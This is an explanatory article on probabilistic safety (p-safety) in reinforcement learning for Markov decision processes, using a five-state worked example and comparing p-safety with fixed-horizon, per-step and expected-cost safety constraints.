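# Probabilistic safety (p-safety) for reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes

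## The setting: an agent that learns where some states are forbidden

Probabilistic safety, or p-safety, requires that the probability of a system entering a forbidden state before it reaches its goal not exceed a chosen number p. It comes from control theory, where researchers applied it from 2017 on to physical systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) developed it for the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Later work extended it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

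Trial and error is poorly suited to self-driving cars and power plants, where some errors are unacceptable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (2024), Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu look for rules of behaviour that are safe even while the agent is still learning. Their example is a robot that must reach a goal without hitting objects on its path, which control engineers call a reach-avoid problem.

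### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, ..., the agent is in state X_t, takes action A_t, and then moves to a random next state X_{t+1}. The transition probability P(x, a, y) is the probability that the next state is y when the agent takes action a in state x. For each state and action, these probabilities sum to one, and they stay the same over time.

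The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Meeting this condition is mainly up to whoever defines the states. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small Pac-Man game in which the agent should collect the food and avoid the ghost. The agent observes the location and direction of Pac-Man, ghost and food. If the designer left out the ghost's direction, two situations with different dangers would count as one state, and any risk computed for that state would be wrong for at least one of them.

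The reward r(x, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state x. In the Pac-Man game, it is +100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise, which favours short games. Several papers on p-safety have the agent minimise a cost instead, which is equivalent because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | x) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state x. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. Goodall and colleagues give the most general definition, in which a policy may depend on the whole path so far. Wisniewski and Bujorianu consider only policies that depend on the current state and do not change over time. An agent that cares about reward alone can do just as well with these policies.

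Once the policy is fixed, no choice remains and only chance is left. The process then moves from x to y with probability Σ_a π(a | x) P(x, a, y), the average of the transition probabilities over the actions that the policy might take. A single run of the process is a trajectory, a sequence x₀, a₀, x₁, a₁, x₂ and so on. Its probability is a product with two factors per step, one for the policy's choice of action and one for the transition that follows:

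π(a₀ | x₀) · P(x₀, a₀, x₁) · π(a₁ | x₁) · P(x₁, a₁, x₂) · …

### Living, unsafe and goal states

The designer divides the states into three non-overlapping sets. The unsafe set U contains the forbidden states, the goal set E contains the target states, and the living set H contains the remaining states, where the agent still has decisions to make. The term "living set" comes from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026). The same group's earlier papers call H the taboo set.

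The hitting time of a set is the first step at which the process is in it. For a set B,

τ_B = min{t ≥ 0 : X_t ∈ B},

with τ_B = ∞ if the process never gets there. A hitting time is random, because different runs of the same policy reach B at different steps or not at all. The event that matters for p-safety, entering an unsafe state before a goal state, is then simply τ_U < τ_E. The symbol τ without a subscript stands for the smaller of the two, the step at which the process first leaves the living set.

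Papers differ on what happens after the agent enters U. In the 2024 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues, the process stops there, as it does at the goal. In their 2026 paper, the agent can leave U and continue to the goal, since a robot may stray briefly into a dangerous area, and a medical treatment may have bad effects that doctors can reverse. This choice affects the reward or cost the agent collects after entering U, but not the probability of τ_U < τ_E under a given policy, which depends only on what happens up to the first entry.

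When the process stops at either set, the agent's expected total reward is

J = E[ r(X₀, A₀) + r(X₁, A₁) + … + r(X_{τ−1}, A_{τ−1}) ],

a sum whose number of terms is itself random. Much of the other work on safe reinforcement learning fixes the number of steps in advance or lets the process run forever. Here the process has to leave H sooner or later, or the sum might never end, and Wisniewski and Bujorianu assume that it does so with probability one. The 2024 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues asks for more: a fixed number of steps within which every run has ended. A process that leaves H with probability one half at each step meets the first condition and fails the second, since no number of steps is certain to be enough.

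### A five-state example

The 2024 paper contains an MDP small enough to solve by hand. States 1, 2 and 3 are living states, state 4 is unsafe and state 5 is the goal. The agent starts in state 1 and has two actions in each living state.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 (0.9) or 3 (0.1) | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 (0.1) or 3 (0.9) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4, unsafe (0.8) or 5, goal (0.2) | 2 |
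| 2 | 2 | 3 (0.2) or 5, goal (0.8) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4, unsafe (0.8) or 5, goal (0.2) | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5, goal (1) | 1 |

Under the deterministic policy that chooses action 1 in states 1 and 3 and action 2 in state 2, one possible trajectory starts in state 1 at step 0. The agent takes action 1, earns 1 and moves to state 2. There it takes action 2, earns another 1 and moves to state 3, which is the less likely outcome. In state 3 it takes action 1 and earns 4. At step 3 it is in state 4 and the process stops. The total reward is 6, and the hitting times are τ_U = 3, τ_E = ∞ and τ = 3. The trajectory has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144. No run in this MDP lasts longer than three steps, so the stricter of the two stopping conditions holds.

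Six is also the largest total that any trajectory can earn, and this one ended in the forbidden state. A trajectory with the same actions that reaches the goal at the last step also earns 6. Rewards depend on the current state and action, not on the next state, so entering state 4 does not reduce the agent's total.

Reward and safety conflict in state 3, where both actions end the run. Action 1 gives a reward of 4 but leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.8, while action 2 gives 1 and always leads to the goal. An agent that maximises reward takes action 1. In state 2 it narrowly prefers action 1, which gives 2, to action 2, which gives 1.8 on average (1 immediately, plus a 0.2 chance of collecting 4 in state 3). In state 1 the rewards are equal and the actions differ only in where they lead, so the agent prefers action 2, which leads with probability 0.9 to state 3 and its risky reward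 of 4.

### What learning adds

An agent that has the whole table can calculate a good policy. In reinforcement learning, the column of probabilities is missing. In the 2024 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues, the agent works in episodes, each of which starts in the same state and ends in U or E. At every step it observes the reward and the next state, and it has to use these observations from many episodes in place of the missing probabilities.

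An agent with no prior information can discover that action 1 in state 3 is dangerous only by taking it, and it must do so more than once because a single bad outcome is weak evidence about a probability. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes an ordinary reinforcement learning agent as typically exploring at random and carrying out undesired actions several times before it learns to avoid them. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the two actions in state 3 would end up in state 4 on 40 per cent of its visits to state 3. Much of the work on p-safe learning therefore gives the agent some knowledge at the start, such as one action in each state that is known to be harmless.

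Methods for the unknown case are either model-based or model-free. A model is any description of the environment from which one can calculate the transition probabilities or simulate the next state. Model-based methods are given a model or estimate one from data, then use it to calculate a policy. For instance, they can estimate the probability of moving from x to y under action a by dividing the number of such moves by the number of times the agent took a in x. Model-free methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, do not estimate a model. After each observation, they directly update the policy or their predictions of long-run reward or risk. Some authors use these terms differently. Mazumdar and colleagues call their 2024 setting model-free because the agent is not given the true probabilities, but their algorithm estimates those probabilities and plans with the estimates, so it is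 model-based in the sense used here.

### Why "never enter U" is often impossible

The simplest safety rule would be an absolute ban on entering unsafe states. In the five-state example, the agent can avoid state 4, the unsafe state, by always taking action 2 in states 2 and 3, but no trajectory under such a policy earns more than 3. The ban is possible only because action 2 in state 3 always leads to the goal. If that action instead led to state 4 with probability 0.01, no policy could rule out an accident, because both actions in state 1 can lead to state 3, and both actions in state 3 could then lead to state 4.

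Real systems tend to resemble the altered table. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) considers systems that a random disturbance pushes at every step. It notes that in general no controller can keep the state within its limits with probability one without a further condition, such as a maximum size for the disturbances. If a model of the wind puts no upper limit on gusts, a drone hovering near a wall has some probability of hitting it at every moment. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a probability threshold partly so that they can study systems for which no policy is safe with certainty. They also use it because tolerating some risk can improve the reward, even where a safe policy exists, as in the example.

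Small risks also add up. If the probability of entering U is at least b at every step, the probability of lasting n steps is at most (1 − b)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With b = 0.01, this bound is about 37 per cent after 100 steps and below 1 per cent after 500. Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning against safety rules that limit the risk at each instant but give the process no goal at which to stop. They argue that under such a rule the agent eventually visits an unsafe state with probability one. Their proof assumes a constant positive risk per step. Some such assumption is needed, because an agent that reaches a region with no risk can stay safe forever.

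For systems with continuous states and disturbances of limited size, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that some starting state has a positive probability of remaining safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a region, the system is certain to fail eventually from every starting state. If there is a goal set, the agent only has to stay safe until it reaches that set, rather than forever.

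Not knowing the transition probabilities is a separate obstacle. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls a guarantee of perfect safety "impractical" when the dynamics are unknown, and aims for safety with high probability instead. Even if an agent takes an action 100 times without an accident, the action may not be harmless, since one with a 3 per cent risk each time would produce the same record about one time in twenty.

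Krasowski and colleagues survey methods that give hard guarantees of an agent's safety both during and after training. All of these methods need a model in advance that covers every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. Even when such a model exists, engineers often weaken the requirement. In autonomous driving, for instance, they may prove only "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable collisions that other road users cause.

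## Stating the requirement: what p-safety means and what must be chosen

Because some risk usually remains, the designer has to state how much is acceptable. In p-safety, the limit applies to the safety function. For a policy π and a starting state x, this is

S_π(x) = P[τ_U < τ_E | X₀ = x],

the probability that a run from x enters the unsafe set U before the goal set E. It equals 1 for states in U and 0 for states in E, so lower values are safer. The state x is p-safe under π if S_π(x) ≤ p, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance.

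Under the policy that chooses action 1 in states 1 and 3 of the five-state example and action 2 in state 2, two trajectories from state 1 end in state 4, the unsafe state. One is the run described earlier, through states 2 and 3, with probability 0.144. The other passes through state 3 only and has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so S(1) = 0.144 + 0.08 = 0.224. From state 2, the agent can reach state 4 only through state 3, so S(2) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and S(3) = 0.8. With p = 0.5, the threshold Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) use for this MDP, states 1 and 2 are p-safe under this policy and state 3 is not. Larger MDPs have too many trajectories to list, but solving a set of linear equations gives the same values.

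An accident counts in full no matter how late in the run it happens. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses the same convention and calls its requirement "undiscounted".

The definition limits the probability of an accident but does not require the agent to reach its goal. An agent that circles forever in a harmless part of the living set has S = 0 but never reaches its goal. If the process is certain to leave the living set, every run reaches either U or E first, so the probability of reaching the goal first is 1 − S, an identity Wisniewski and Bujorianu use in *Safe Dynamic Programming*. A p-safe agent then reaches its goal without an accident with probability at least 1 − p.

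### From hybrid systems to Markov decision processes

The quantity that p-safety bounds was studied before it had that name. Probability theory has long had "taboo probabilities", the chances of getting from one state to another without passing through a forbidden set, and Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021) point out the connection in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains*. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) also concerns which of two sets is reached first, but its title refers to the probability of reaching the target first, not the forbidden set.

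Wisniewski and Bujorianu introduced p-safety in a 2017 conference paper on stochastic hybrid systems. Wisniewski, Bujorianu and Sloth (2020), in *p-Safe Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Processes*, developed it for systems that follow fixed laws of motion between random jumps. They wanted a definition that captures the engineering question, is mathematically sound and, if possible, allows numerical computation. In these papers, the goal is everything outside the region under study.

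In 2021, Bujorianu and colleagues turned to Markov chains, which they call "the simplest stochastic processes", because they had difficulty with the mixture of continuous motion and jumps. In a Markov chain the states are separate, and the safety function is a list of numbers, one for each state.

A Markov chain has no actions, so one can assess its safety but not improve it. *Safe Dynamic Programming*, a preprint from the same year, added actions and posed the problem of minimising cost while keeping S at or below p. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023) treat the same problem in a journal article, *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Markov Decision Processes*.

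Also in 2021, Wisniewski and Bujorianu's *Safety of Stochastic Systems* traced p-safety to the reach-avoid problem in control theory and to safety engineering, where risk assessment begins by identifying hazards. They suggest that the hazards in p-safety are the starting states from which the probability of an accident exceeds p.

### Which starting states the limit covers

Both reinforcement learning papers by Mazumdar and colleagues require S(x₀) ≤ p for a single starting state x₀. This suits a robot that always starts from the same dock, but it does not limit the risk once a run is under way. In the example, the policy is p-safe from state 1 at p = 0.5, but an agent that reaches state 3 faces an 80 per cent chance of an accident. The policy still meets the limit at state 1 because the agent does not always reach state 3.

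*Safe Dynamic Programming* sets the stricter requirement that S(x) ≤ p for every living state, or every state in a chosen set of starting states. In the example with p = 0.5, the agent may choose action 1 in state 3 with probability at most 0.625, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. This restriction reduces reward, but it makes sense if an operator may restart the system in any state, or if nobody should ever be in a situation with a risk above p.

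A third possibility is to average over the starts. Suppose that a run begins in state x with probability μ(x). The requirement is then

Σ_x μ(x) S(x) ≤ p,

which Wisniewski and colleagues call weak p-safety, as opposed to strong p-safety, the requirement for each state separately. If the three living states of the example are equally likely starts, the average is (0.224 + 0.16 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.39. The policy passes at p = 0.5 although state 3 does not.

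A system can meet a limit on its average failure probability even if its failures are concentrated in a few starts. With p = 0.01, a system that always fails from 1 per cent of its starts and never fails from the others is weakly p-safe. If the starts correspond to different patients or neighbourhoods, the same people bear all the risk.

The 2020 article also applies the weak definition to part of the state space. A set A is weakly p-safe if the probability of starting in A *and* then having an accident is at most p. In the article's example, p is 0.6, and three regions contain 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the starts, with accident probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The first two regions together are weakly p-safe, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19 (the article gives 0.181, an arithmetic slip). The whole space has a total of 0.82, so it is not weakly p-safe. But the total for the first two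 regions is low mainly because few runs start there. Of the runs that do, 0.19/0.3, or 63 per cent, end in an accident, which is above the threshold. *Safety of Stochastic Systems* also defines p-safety for the start distribution as a whole, which avoids this difficulty.

Any method for p-safety from a single starting state also works for weak p-safety. As a footnote in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) notes, one can always replace the start distribution μ with a single new initial state whose only action leads to each old starting state x with probability μ(x).

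Weak p-safety also covers sequences of events. To find the probability that a system enters one dangerous set and then another, Wisniewski and colleagues use the distribution of the states where it enters the first set as the initial distribution for the second stage.

Whichever version the designer chooses, at least one policy must be able to meet it. In the altered example from the previous section, where action 2 in state 3 leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.01, the safest policy has S(1) = 0.0028, S(2) = 0.002 and S(3) = 0.01. A threshold of 0.005 is therefore achievable from states 1 and 2 but not from state 3. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) uses this idea to verify a system by computing the set of starting states from which some policy keeps the accident probability at or below a given level.

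### What happens after an accident

Since only the first entry into the unsafe set U affects S, a run that spends one step in U counts the same as a run that stays there for an hour. If the duration or number of violations matters, the designer also needs a limit on the expected cost.

Ending the run at the first accident is simple, but it can give the agent an incentive to crash. Suppose each step has a cost of 1 until the run ends, the safe route takes 50 steps, and a crash after 10 steps ends the run. Crashing then gives a total cost of 10 instead of 50, so an agent that minimises cost will crash as often as its allowance p permits. A large penalty for entering U removes this incentive. So does letting the run continue after a crash, because the agent still incurs the cost of the remaining steps.

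If the run continues after an accident, the designer must also specify what the agent does next. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* compares a formulation that stops at the accident with one that covers a fixed number of steps, and notes that the first leaves these later actions undefined. The 2026 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues assumes that the agent can reach the goal from every unsafe state under every deterministic policy, which rules out a robot that a collision could disable permanently.

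### When to stop counting

A limit on the probability of an accident is incomplete until the designer specifies the period it covers, because small risks add up. A constant 1 per cent risk per step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident over 100 steps.

In p-safety the period normally ends when the agent reaches the goal, which limits the total risk. In one state of a small Markov chain from Bujorianu and colleagues, the process enters the unsafe set at the next step with probability 0.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is. The risk is the same at every step, but the total probability of entering the unsafe set is only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one in six, because most runs soon reach the goal. Without the goal, the process would stay in that state until it entered the unsafe set, so an accident would be certain.

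The main alternative is to count accidents over a set number of steps (a fixed horizon). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint and lists it among seven common ways to state a safety requirement. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses such a constraint, with a distribution over starting states, in a theory tested on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

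With a fixed horizon, the probability covers a definite number of steps, so nobody has to prove that every run ends. But the choice of horizon can change whether a policy meets the safety limit. In the five-state example, the accident through states 2 and 3 happens at step 3, so a two-step horizon includes only the shorter route and gives a risk of 0.08 instead of 0.224. The policy would then meet a limit of 0.1 even though it exceeds that limit over the full run. A fixed horizon is most suitable when the task itself ends at a fixed time, such as the end of a work shift.

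A random stopping time includes the whole task, however long it takes, but it requires assuming that the task ends. Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) assume that the process leaves the living and unsafe states with probability one. This does not imply their conclusion that some fixed number of steps bounds the length of every run. In the earlier example, the process ends with probability one half at each step, so it ends with probability one but can run for any number of steps. A designer who needs a maximum length can impose a time limit.

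Wisniewski and colleagues combine the two by counting an accident only if it happens before both the goal and a time T, such as the lifetime of the system or the moment it receives a new task. *Safety of Stochastic Systems* drops T, because one can express a time limit by making time part of the state. In an MDP, each state becomes a pair of the old state and the current step, and every living state at step T is added to E. Runs that time out then also end in E, so S is still the probability of an accident, but 1 − S is no longer the probability of success. The best policy may also depend on the time left, because an agent close to step T can take a route whose dangers come after T.

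### Limits on the risk at each instant

Some requirements limit the risk at each step rather than the risk accumulated over the run. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) places an upper bound on the probability of being in each state at each step. Its example is autonomous vehicles searching a disaster area, where safety conditions may forbid frequent visits to certain regions. For a large group of vehicles, such a bound limits the share in a dangerous region at any one time.

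Lemma 1 in the 2024 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues formalizes their argument, mentioned earlier, that an accident is eventually certain under such limits if there is no goal. It is aimed at a later article in this line of work, by El Chamie, Açıkmeşe and two others. In the lemma, the process stops on entering U, and the limit keeps b, the probability that the process is in U at an instant t, below a given bound. The proof takes the probability of first entering U at step t to be (1 − b)^{t−1} b, and these terms sum to 1.

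The sum is correct, but b stands for two different things. In the constraint, it is the probability of being in U at time t. In the sum, it is the hazard, which is the probability of entering U at the next step given that the process has not yet entered it. The sum requires a constant hazard, but the constraint sets only an upper bound, so the risk can fall over time. If the hazard starts at 0.01 and halves at each step, the probability of ever entering U is less than 2 per cent.

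If every hazard is below 1, an accident is eventually certain exactly when the hazards h₁, h₂, h₃, … add up to infinity. A hazard that falls slowly towards zero can meet this condition. With h_t = 0.01/t, an accident is eventually certain, but the probability of one within the first million steps is only about 13 per cent.

The opposite of the lemma's conclusion holds if U is absorbing, meaning that the process stays in U once it enters. The probability of being in U at time t then equals the probability of having entered U by time t. If this never exceeds d, the probability of ever entering U is at most d. Limiting the probability of being in U to d at each time is therefore equivalent to p-safety with p = d and no goal set.

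The criticism is stronger when the process can leave U, because a limit on the probability of being in U at each instant does not then determine how many runs ever enter it. Suppose that probability is 1 per cent at each of 100 instants. If the same runs are in U every time, only 1 per cent of runs ever enter it. If no run is in U more than once, every run enters it. If visits at different instants are independent, about 63 per cent do.

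The per-step probabilities of being in U give an upper bound on the total probability of entering U during a run, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Keeping the probability of being in U at or below p/n at each of n steps therefore keeps the total at or below p. Wachi and colleagues explain that the joint constraint is hard to solve directly, and that some researchers replace it with a limit on this sum. That limit is safe but can be much too strict, because it counts a run once for every step the run spends in U.

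*Safe Dynamic Programming* gives a rule for individual steps that does guarantee p-safety. In every living state, the probability of entering U at the next step must be at most p/(1 − p) times the probability of reaching E at the next step. For p = 1/6 the factor is 1/5, the same ratio as in the Markov chain above. If the rule holds everywhere, then over the whole run S ≤ (1 − S) · p/(1 − p), and so S ≤ p. The rule is attractive because one can check each state using only its own transition probabilities.

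The paper proves that a system obeying the rule is p-safe, but it words the result as if every p-safe system obeyed the rule, which is false. For example, a state might lead to U with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a second state, from which the agent always reaches the goal. Both states are p-safe for p = 0.1, but the first breaks the rule, which allows no risk in a state where the goal is not one step away. For a long journey, the rule is therefore almost the absolute ban that p-safety was meant to replace.

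### Choosing the value of p

Wisniewski and colleagues relate p to engineering practice with the equation risk = p × price, where price is the loss from an accident. If a collision costs €200,000 and the operator accepts an average loss of €20 per run, then p = 0.0001.

An operator who thinks in numbers of accidents can divide the tolerable number by the number of runs. One accident in 10,000 deliveries again gives p = 0.0001. This is an average, and if each delivery has exactly this risk and the deliveries are independent, the probability of at least one accident in 10,000 is 63 per cent. To keep that probability at or below 5 per cent, the operator can set p = 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005, which is twenty times stricter. This value is enough even if the deliveries are not independent, for the same reason as with the steps of a single run.

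A value of p means little without a definition of a run. If a warehouse robot has p = 0.0001 per trip and makes 50 trips in a day, it may have up to a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident that day. If the designer instead counts the whole day as one run and keeps the same p, the requirement becomes about fifty times stricter. The five-state example uses p = 0.5 to make the arithmetic easy to follow, but that value would be far too high for almost any real machine.

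### The risk of an accident and the risk of being misled

An agent that learns from data may, by bad luck, get an unrepresentative sample and adopt a policy that it wrongly judges to be p-safe. The confidence parameter δ is the maximum allowed probability of this error, which comes from chance in the data rather than the chance within a run that p describes. Notation varies between papers, and Mestres and colleagues use δ for what is called p here.

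| Source | Starts covered | Accidents count until | Accident limit | Confidence parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisniewski and colleagues (2020) | each state, or a distribution | goal or time T | p | none |
| Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021 preprint) | every living state | goal | p | none |
| Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) | one state | goal | p | w |
| Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) | one state | goal | p | δ |
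| Wachi and colleagues (2024) | a distribution | fixed horizon | ξ | none |
| Mestres and colleagues (2026) | a distribution | fixed horizon | δ | δ̄ |

The two risks combine simply for a single run. With probability at most δ, the data have misled the agent, and then nothing limits the probability of an accident, which could be as high as 1. Otherwise it is at most p. The overall probability of an accident is therefore at most

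δ + (1 − δ)p ≤ p + δ.

The 2024 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues guarantees a safe policy with probability at least 1 − 2w and sets w = 0.01 in its example, so δ = 0.02. With p = 0.5, the overall risk is at most 0.51. For a stricter p, δ can make up most of the bound. For example, a policy that is 0.001-safe with 99 per cent confidence has an overall risk of at most about 0.011, of which δ contributes 0.01.

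The sum p + δ is a poor summary of the risk over many runs with the same learned policy. If a company installs this policy in 1,000 robots and each makes one run, then with probability at least 99 per cent the expected number of accidents is at most one. Otherwise the policy itself is faulty, and because every robot uses it, all 1,000 might crash. Further runs do not average out this kind of failure, so a specification for a fleet should state p and δ separately.

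It should also say how much of the learning process δ covers. The 2024 paper sets its error margins wide enough for the guarantee to apply to all K training episodes at once. Mestres and colleagues instead give a confidence level for each policy update, and their bound on violations over K updates holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ̄ must be 0.00005.

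A small δ often requires little extra data. In the 2024 paper, the margins depend on w only through a logarithm. For the five-state example with 1,000 episodes, reducing w from 0.01 to 0.001 requires only about 16 per cent more data for the same margins. Reducing p, however, may force the agent to give up reward no matter how much data it has.

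## How a limit on probability differs from a limit on expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits an average, not a probability. The standard model is the constrained MDP, in which each state and action has a safety cost c(x, a) as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

J_c = E[ c(X₀, A₀) + γ c(X₁, A₁) + γ² c(X₂, A₂) + … ] ≤ d.

Here d is the budget. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less unless γ = 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives this as the usual formulation, with γ below 1. The designer's choice of cost, discount factor and budget determines whether the limit on J_c also limits the probability of an accident.

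### What an average hides

Suppose each step in the unsafe set U costs 1, without discounting. One robot spends exactly one step in U on every run. Another spends 100 steps there in 1 per cent of its runs and none in the others. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the first has an accident probability of 100 per cent and the second has one of 1 per cent. A budget of d = 1 permits both robots, while p-safety with p = 0.05 permits only the second.

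If N is the number of steps that a run spends in U, then

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

The expected cost is the accident probability multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a run that has an accident. An agent can therefore stay within the limit by having fewer accidents or shorter ones, and it will choose whichever sacrifices less reward. If a quick shortcut through U increases reward, the agent may take it on every run.

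Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, consider expected-cost limits often unsuitable for tasks like autonomous driving, where even one collision is unacceptable. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a policy can stay within its expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour. A p-safe policy can also produce such bursts, but in no more than a fraction p of its runs.

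### When the two limits coincide

The probability of an event is the expected value of its indicator, a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) use this fact to write the accident probability as an expected cost. They add an extra state, to which the process moves from any unsafe state and where it then stays. That move costs 1 and every other move costs nothing, so a run's total cost is 1 if it enters U and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of an accident, and a budget of d = p gives p-safety.

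The cost can also fall one step earlier, while the agent is still in the living set. Let κ(x, a) be the one-step risk, the probability that action a in state x leads straight into U. Then

S(x) = E[ κ(X₀, A₀) + κ(X₁, A₁) + … + κ(X_{τ−1}, A_{τ−1}) | X₀ = x ].

As Wisniewski and Bujorianu point out, this has the same form as the expected total reward, with the one-step risk in place of the reward. Under the earlier policy for the five-state example, the only risky choice is action 1 in state 3, where κ = 0.8. From state 1, the agent reaches state 3 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The expected total is 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224, which matches the value found by listing the trajectories.

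P-safety is a special case of an expected-cost limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats limits on the probability of failure this way, giving examples such as legged robots falling and production machinery breaking down.

The construction is more complicated if the run continues after an accident. The cost of entering U then depends on whether the agent has been there before, which the current state may not show. The designer can add a yes-or-no flag to the state to record this. But once the flag is set, further visits to U cost nothing, so the safety limit gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Geibel and Wysotzki accept this in their main application, a chemical feed tank whose level and concentrations must stay within fixed ranges throughout the run. In that task, a single violation means the run has failed, and later violations don't change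 the result.

### A cost for every unsafe step

Many designers charge for every step in U, which needs no flag. Markov's inequality connects this cost to the accident probability. For any variable N that is never negative and any a > 0,

P(N ≥ a) ≤ E[N] / a.

If a = 1 and N is the number of unsafe steps, the accident probability is at most E[N], so a budget of d = p is enough for p-safety. A budget of 1 or more does not limit the accident probability, because every probability is at most 1.

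E[N] is the sum of the per-step probabilities of being in U, so limiting E[N] is the same as limiting that sum, as in the previous section, and can be much too strict. Suppose that state 4 in the five-state example no longer ends the run, and that the agent stays there with probability 0.75 at each step and otherwise moves to the goal. Each accident then lasts four steps on average. The accident probability from state 1 is still 0.224, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 4 × 0.224 = 0.896. The policy is therefore p-safe for p = 0.5 but exceeds a budget of 0.5 on E[N].

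With a fixed horizon there is also a bound in the other direction. If the states at steps 0 to T count, N cannot exceed T + 1. Writing S for the probability of an accident within the horizon,

E[N] ≤ p implies S ≤ p, and S ≤ p implies E[N] ≤ (T + 1)p.

For p = 0.05 and 100 counted steps, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05 ensures that the probability of an accident is at most 0.05, which in turn ensures that the expected number is at most 5. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves the first implication. However, its guarantee that some policy meets the stricter limit on the expected number requires a policy whose accident probability is at most p/(T + 1), which is 0.0005 here.

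Chen and colleagues convert the two implications into bounds on reward. Let V_prob be the best expected reward under the limit S ≤ p, and V_count the best under the limit E[N] ≤ p. They prove that

V_count ≤ V_prob ≤ V_count + λ p T/(T + 1).

The first inequality holds because every policy that meets the count limit also meets the probability limit. In the second, λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer relaxes the count limit, expressed as a share of time spent in U. Every policy with S ≤ p spends at most a share p of its time in U on average, so relaxing the count limit from p/(T + 1) to p admits all of these policies. This raises the best reward by at most λ times the difference between the two shares.

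This upper bound assumes that the agent can represent any policy. It does not guarantee a small loss when p is small, because λ can grow as the limit tightens. At p = 0 the two requirements are identical, since both forbid entering U.

In the same paper, a simulated lunar lander had to keep its speed below a limit throughout each landing, with a target of 95 per cent safe landings. Training without a constraint gave 84.3 per cent safe landings, and training with a cumulative constraint gave 89.0 per cent. Two methods that used the probability directly gave 93.3 and 95.3 per cent, the first with about the same reward as the cumulative method. In CarGoal1, a simulated driving task, the probabilistic method had a higher return than the cumulative one (14.62 against 7.85) and a higher share of safe runs (99.06 against 89.38 per cent).

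These results favour the probability limit but do not isolate its effect. The two methods compared on CarGoal1 also use different learning algorithms, and the cumulative method's safety varied between runs with a standard deviation of almost 30 percentage points. In the lander test, a policy that met the strict count limit would have been safe in at least 95 per cent of landings. The trained policy was safe in only 89.0 per cent, so it either missed that limit or had a looser one.

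### What discounting does to the limit

With discounting, expected cost no longer equals accident probability, even when only the first entry into U incurs a cost, because an accident at step t adds γᵗ to the total instead of 1. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.99 and a cost budget of 0.05, assuming all accidents happen at the same step.

| Step of the accident | Cost of the accident | Highest accident probability within the budget |
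|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 13.7% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 37.3% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 100% |

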